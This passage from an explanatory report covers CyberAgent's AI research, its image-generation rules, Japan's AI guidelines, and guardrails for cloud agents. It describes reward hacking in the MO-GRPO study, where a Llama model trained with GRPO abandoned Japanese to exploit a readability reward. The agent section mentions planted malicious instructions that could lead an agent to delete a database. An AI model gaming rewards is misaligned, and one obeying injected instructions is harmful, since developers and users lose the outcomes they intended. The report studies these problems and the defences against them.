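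In 2024, Jinnai and colleagues proposed regularized best-of-N, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that is far from what the model normally writes. One version measures this distance by how improbable the answer is. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) instead favours answers that resemble the other candidates. Suppose a strange answer has a reward of 0.95 and an average similarity of 0.2 to the rest, while an ordinary one has 0.85 and 0.6. Plain best-of-N picks the strange answer because its reward is higher. If similarity counts for half as much as reward, the totals are 1.05 and 1.15, and the ordinary answer wins. The drawback is that answers that are unusual because they are excellent also lose points.

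Training on several rewards at once creates another opening. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, found a flaw in GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that CyberAgent later used for CAT-Thinking. GRPO's measure of how far an answer beats its group's average is the "advantage":

advantage = (total reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

GRPO adds the rewards together before calculating the advantage, so the reward that varies most dominates the total. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their total has a standard deviation of √(1² + 5²), or about 5.1. The advantage has a correlation of 1/5.1, or 0.20, with the first reward and 5/5.1, or 0.98, with the second. The model learns very little from the first reward, however important it is. MO-GRPO calculates a separate advantage for each reward and then adds the advantages together, which makes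 both correlations 0.71.

The researchers trained three models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into easy Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability score falls when text contains difficult Japanese words. With GRPO, Meta's Llama model eventually stopped using Japanese and returned simplified English, which scored 0.99 out of 1 for readability in one example. The model trained with MO-GRPO translated the same sentence into Japanese, but it used the loanword for homework to translate "working from home".

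GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' translations with those of the same models before training:

| Model | Win rate with GRPO | Win rate with MO-GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sarashina | 66.0% | 76.8% |
| Qwen | 53.0% | 88.8% |
| Llama | 35.6% | 68.8% |

The same thing happened with translation into Chinese. Before training, 14.7% of Llama's translations were not in Chinese. GRPO raised this to 68.7%, while MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%. The researchers also tried adding a large penalty for any output in the wrong language. This cut the figure to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO, and brought their win rates close together, at 71.5% and 74.0%. A developer who notices an exploit can often fix it by hand, so MO-GRPO is most valuable for exploits that nobody has noticed.

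MO-GRPO did less well when the rewards conflicted. In a test of following instructions, one reward tended to favour long answers and the other favoured answers of a set length. GRPO improved the first at the expense of the second, while MO-GRPO barely changed either. The researchers consider this the right outcome, but it also means that training achieved very little.

Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that they used automatic judges and tested no more than two rewards on a real task. Giving rewards equal influence is also the wrong goal when one matters more, as safety usually does compared with style. They suggest weighting the rewards but did not test this. The journal *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* published the paper in 2026, and *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, cites it.

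### English preferences and Japanese morality

Most preference data is in English and reflects the views of English-speaking annotators, but developers often use it for other languages, either directly or in translation. In *Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change the Commonsense Morality of Language Models?*, Jinnai (2024) tested how this affects Japanese models, using JCommonsenseMorality, a dataset of moral judgements about everyday situations in Japan.

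Models aligned with mostly English data made better judgements than models given only ordinary fine-tuning, and models fine-tuned on JCommonsenseMorality did better still. Jinnai concludes that some parts of everyday morality carry over between cultures and others may not. The second claim has weaker support, because training on the same kind of question as the test should improve a model's results regardless of culture. The gap between the two models therefore probably overstates the cultural difference.

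## What has CyberAgent said about AI safety and Japan's AI guidelines?

CyberAgent's most detailed published rules on AI are for employees who use image generators. They mainly cover copyright, a legal risk for a company that makes advertisements, games and anime. CyberAgent staff have also taken part in two government panels, and its engineers write about AI under their own names on the company's developer blog. These posts are evidence of what particular teams do, but they aren't company policy.

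### The image-generation guidelines

CyberAgent gave the guidelines to its staff in February 2024 and announced them publicly in early April, along with an interview on its website, according to Automaton's *Cygames’ parent company announces policy on generative AI use*. Pineda, in *Cygames*, summarises the rules:

- Employees should not enter personal or confidential information into AI tools.
- They should not deliberately use the tools to make something similar to another work.
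- Prompts should not include the names of existing works, their creators, celebrities or other well-known people.
- Employees may not upload copyrighted works to train a model without the copyright holder's express permission.
- They have to check whether an image resembles an existing work, and be aware of how the AI can produce something too similar.
- They should treat the image as a starting point and not a final product, and rework it as much as possible.
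- The company's system security and legal groups must inspect the AI tools and the models behind them.

Each division also has someone in charge of monitoring how its staff use AI images, and CyberAgent expects the divisions to write their own rules eventually.

The law on AI images was unsettled, but Kazuyuki Oikawa of the company's creative centre, who was responsible for the guidelines, said in the interview that waiting for clarity would have "a significant negative impact on the company". CyberAgent therefore chose to use AI within limits it considered safe. Oikawa gave the example of designers, who spend a lot of time searching stock libraries for pictures to use in their designs. They could instead generate what they need with Adobe Firefly, which Oikawa considered safe for commercial use. Oikawa also said that the aim was not to replace creators. Kentaro Horii, who represented the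 legal side, said that the drafters had studied real cases in which misuse of AI caused problems.

### How the rules compare with the law

The economy ministry's *コンテンツ制作のための生成AI利活用ガイドブック* (2024), a guidebook on using generative AI to make games, anime and advertisements, explains the legal background. Under Japanese case law, an image infringes copyright if it is similar to an existing work and relies on that work. A human artist relies on a work by having seen and used it. With an AI image, the ministry expects courts to find reliance in most cases where the work was in the model's training data, even if the user had never heard of the work.

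Employees rarely know what a model was trained on, but they can check for similarity. The ministry considers this check essential, for example with a web search or a plagiarism tool, and suggests limits on prompts as an extra precaution. CyberAgent requires both the check and the limits on prompts.

The ban on names is still useful because it makes a resemblance less likely and may limit the company's liability. A court can order someone who infringed unknowingly to stop, but damages and criminal penalties require intent or negligence. An employee who typed the work's title into the prompt would struggle to claim ignorance.

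CyberAgent is stricter than copyright law in two ways. First, its staff can't put an artist's name in a prompt, even though copyright doesn't protect style and an image in an artist's style isn't necessarily an infringement. Second, its staff always need permission to train on copyrighted works. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act generally lets developers do this without permission if the purpose is data analysis and not enjoyment of the works. The exceptions include fine-tuning a model so that it reproduces creative expression from its training data, and copying a database that its owner sells for analysis.

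That rule applies to employees who work with image tools. CyberAgent did not apply the same standard to its language models. OpenCALM's training data included Common Crawl, which has too many web pages for anyone to ask every author for permission.

The ban on celebrities' names has more to do with publicity rights, which let people control the commercial value of their face, name or voice. Japan's Ministry of Justice published guidance in August 2026 on when AI imitations infringe these rights. Its examples of unauthorised use include a song in a voice actor's cloned voice and a video in which a copy of an actor plays a role. The government was still discussing whether new laws were needed. If CyberAgent had waited for the law to settle, as Oikawa feared, it would have waited more than two years.

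### What creators and fans made of it

Clements (2024), in *Chivalrous Promptitude*, called the announcement "something of a line drawn in the sand". Clements, who has written a history of anime, took it as an admission that machines can't really come up with anything original. Clements also pointed out a drawback for designers. They often collect film posters and photographs of actors to settle on a mood, but CyberAgent's rules would not let them build the digital equivalent.

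Clements expected generic prompts to give generic results, such as a mountain view or a temple in the desert. This seems overstated, since a prompt can describe a scene in great detail without naming anyone. The economy ministry recommends making prompts as specific as possible to reduce the chance of an accidental resemblance.

NeverConvex (2024), a reader on Anime News Network's forum, raised a more serious objection and doubted that staff could do the similarity check confidently by hand. Staff might rule out a resemblance to well-known commercial works, but hardly to everything on the art-sharing site DeviantArt. A web search helps only with images that the search engine has indexed. CyberAgent's preference for tools it considers commercially safe reduces the problem but doesn't solve it.

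Fans reacted much more strongly when Cygames, CyberAgent's game studio, later announced a subsidiary, Cygames AI Studio, to develop AI for game creators. About a week later, Cygames acknowledged their anger and admitted that it had not addressed the public debate about generative AI. It said that none of the art in its current products came from generative AI, and promised not to use generative AI in its products without prior notice. For now this is stricter than the 2024 guidelines, under which staff may use AI images as raw material, but Cygames could still use generative AI later if it gives notice.

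### What Japan asks of AI developers

Japan relies mostly on voluntary rules for AI. The communications and economy ministries issued the first version of their AI Guidelines for Business on 19 April 2024, about two weeks after CyberAgent announced its image rules. Version 1.1 followed in March 2025, and the annex, *AI事業者ガイドライン 別添（付属資料）* (2026), has reached version 1.2, dated 31 March 2026. The guidelines are for companies that develop, provide or use AI, and CyberAgent does all three. The main text sets out principles for all these companies, adds guidance for those working with advanced AI systems, and covers AI governance. The guidelines also recommend keeping reasonable logs of how a system was trained and what it did, so that people can investigate accidents.

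The AI Promotion Act of 2025 is mainly a framework for government policy. It calls on companies to cooperate but has no penalties for those that don't.

The rules most relevant to the CALM models are in the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*. An early draft applied to AI in general and cited the EU's AI Act as one of its precedents. A later draft applied only to generative AI and left the EU law out of its statement of purpose. The published code cites version 1.2 of the AI Guidelines for Business, so it probably dates from spring 2026 or later.

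The code isn't legally binding and works by "comply or explain", an approach borrowed from corporate governance. A company that accepts the code publishes a declaration on its website and, for each principle, describes how it complies or explains why it doesn't. It also notifies the Cabinet Office, which publishes a list of these companies with links to their websites but doesn't review their declarations. Companies should update their declarations every year.

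Under the first principle, a developer publishes an outline of:

- the model's name, version history, architecture, terms of use and training methods
- the kinds of training data, including whether any of it is synthetic, and the crawlers that collected it
- its measures to protect intellectual property, such as avoiding pirate sites and obeying websites' instructions to crawlers

The second principle is for people who are involved in or preparing for legal proceedings over a creative work. They can ask whether the training data included material from a particular web address, and the developer should answer if it can easily check. Neither principle requires a company to reveal trade secrets or security information.

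CyberAgent very probably counts as a generative AI developer under the code, since anyone can download its models and the definition applies regardless of why they were released. How the code applies to the models it adapted from other companies is less clear. In one of the Cabinet Office's examples, a company that builds an industry-specific system on another developer's general one is responsible only for its own modifications. By the same logic, CyberAgent would have to describe its Japanese training of Llama or Qwen but not Meta's or Alibaba's pretraining.

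CALM3's model card gives only a token count for the training data, which falls well short of the first principle. To comply, CyberAgent would at least have to name the kinds of data and say how it collected them. It could instead decline and explain why, perhaps by calling the data a trade secret. The Cabinet Office asks people not to criticise a company immediately just because it has left some items out. The code therefore puts little pressure on CyberAgent to disclose more. The second principle could matter more to an author who suspects that CALM3 was trained on their work, because outsiders currently have no way to find out.

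### CyberAgent's dealings with government

Mouri, who heads the AI division's AI creative unit, was one of eleven members of the study group behind the economy ministry's guidebook. According to the ministry's full report, the expert discussions took place between October 2023 and March 2024, so CyberAgent issued its internal guidelines during them. The ministry's advice is similar to CyberAgent's rules. Either may have influenced the other, or both may follow from the same copyright law.

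The guidebook also features CyberAgent's advertising tools. One writes ad text using the company's own language model and GPT-4. It predicts how well each version will perform and repeatedly uses that prediction to try to improve the next one. Another generates text and images for different target audiences. The company can also generate many images of a product in different settings.

The ministry lists precautions for the other three advertising cases in the guidebook but none for CyberAgent's, though the company may well take some. Mass production is hard to reconcile with the company's rule that an AI image is only a starting point, unless people rework the images before they run. The guidebook has no information on whether they do.

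In March 2024 CyberAgent gave a presentation on Ameba, its blogging service with 29 million monthly visitors, to a communications ministry panel on false and harmful information online. Software picks out posts that contain certain keywords, as well as images that resemble past violations. About 15 people, working in shifts around the clock, then review them, usually within 24 hours. CyberAgent was still studying whether AI could make this monitoring more accurate.

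The company told the panel that it could deal with clear violations of its rules fairly easily but found it hard to judge whether a post was true. It had built a generative AI tool, then only for internal use, that leaves this judgement to readers. The tool points out vague wording, sweeping generalisations, emotional appeals and what evidence a post offers. This is a sensible design, because a language model can detect that a claim has no support without up-to-date knowledge. CyberAgent gave no figures for how well the tool works.

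There is less evidence of how CyberAgent has responded to the AI Guidelines for Business. The Japan Advertising Agencies Association (2024) urges its members to follow them, but CyberAgent's membership is unconfirmed. In its governance report, CyberAgent makes a general commitment to law, social norms and ethics. A quick web search found no company-wide AI policy, which is only weak evidence that none exists.

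Several other places where CyberAgent might have stated a position have not been checked, including the Cabinet Office's list of companies that accept the code, public comments to ministries, the membership lists of AI governance bodies and the work of Japan's AI Safety Institute. Interviews and speeches by Fujita, Yamauchi and AI Lab's researchers have also not been checked for statements on severe or long-term AI risk, so their views on it are an open question.

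### Limits on AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, raise a more practical safety problem for CyberAgent's engineers. An agent with permanent access to a company's cloud systems could delete a database because it misunderstood an instruction or because someone planted a malicious one in text it read.

Katayama (2026), in *AIエージェントにGoogle Cloudの操作を任せるためのガードレール*, writes about using Privileged Access Manager as a guardrail for AI agents that operate Google Cloud. Katayama is an engineer at AJA, an advertising technology company in the CyberAgent group, and works on its system for buying advertising space. Google did not design Privileged Access Manager specifically for AI, and describes it as a way to grant extra permissions for a limited time and review the audit logs afterwards. In the standard workflow, which Google Cloud teaches in a training exercise,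 a user requests temporary access and someone else approves it.

This kind of control works even if the agent misbehaves, so it complements safety training like the training CyberAgent gave CALM3. A mistake can affect only what the temporary permissions cover, and only until they expire. The control helps much less if the approver accepts every request or if the permissions allow the harmful action. In those cases, the logs show what happened only after the damage is done.

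Katayama's post covers one team, and other CyberAgent teams may handle agents differently. Others in the company are also interested in the subject. In the same month, yukamiya (2026) wrote a developer blog post, *参加者約 5,000 人が UC Berkeley に集結*, about a California conference on AI agents, including its sessions on governance.
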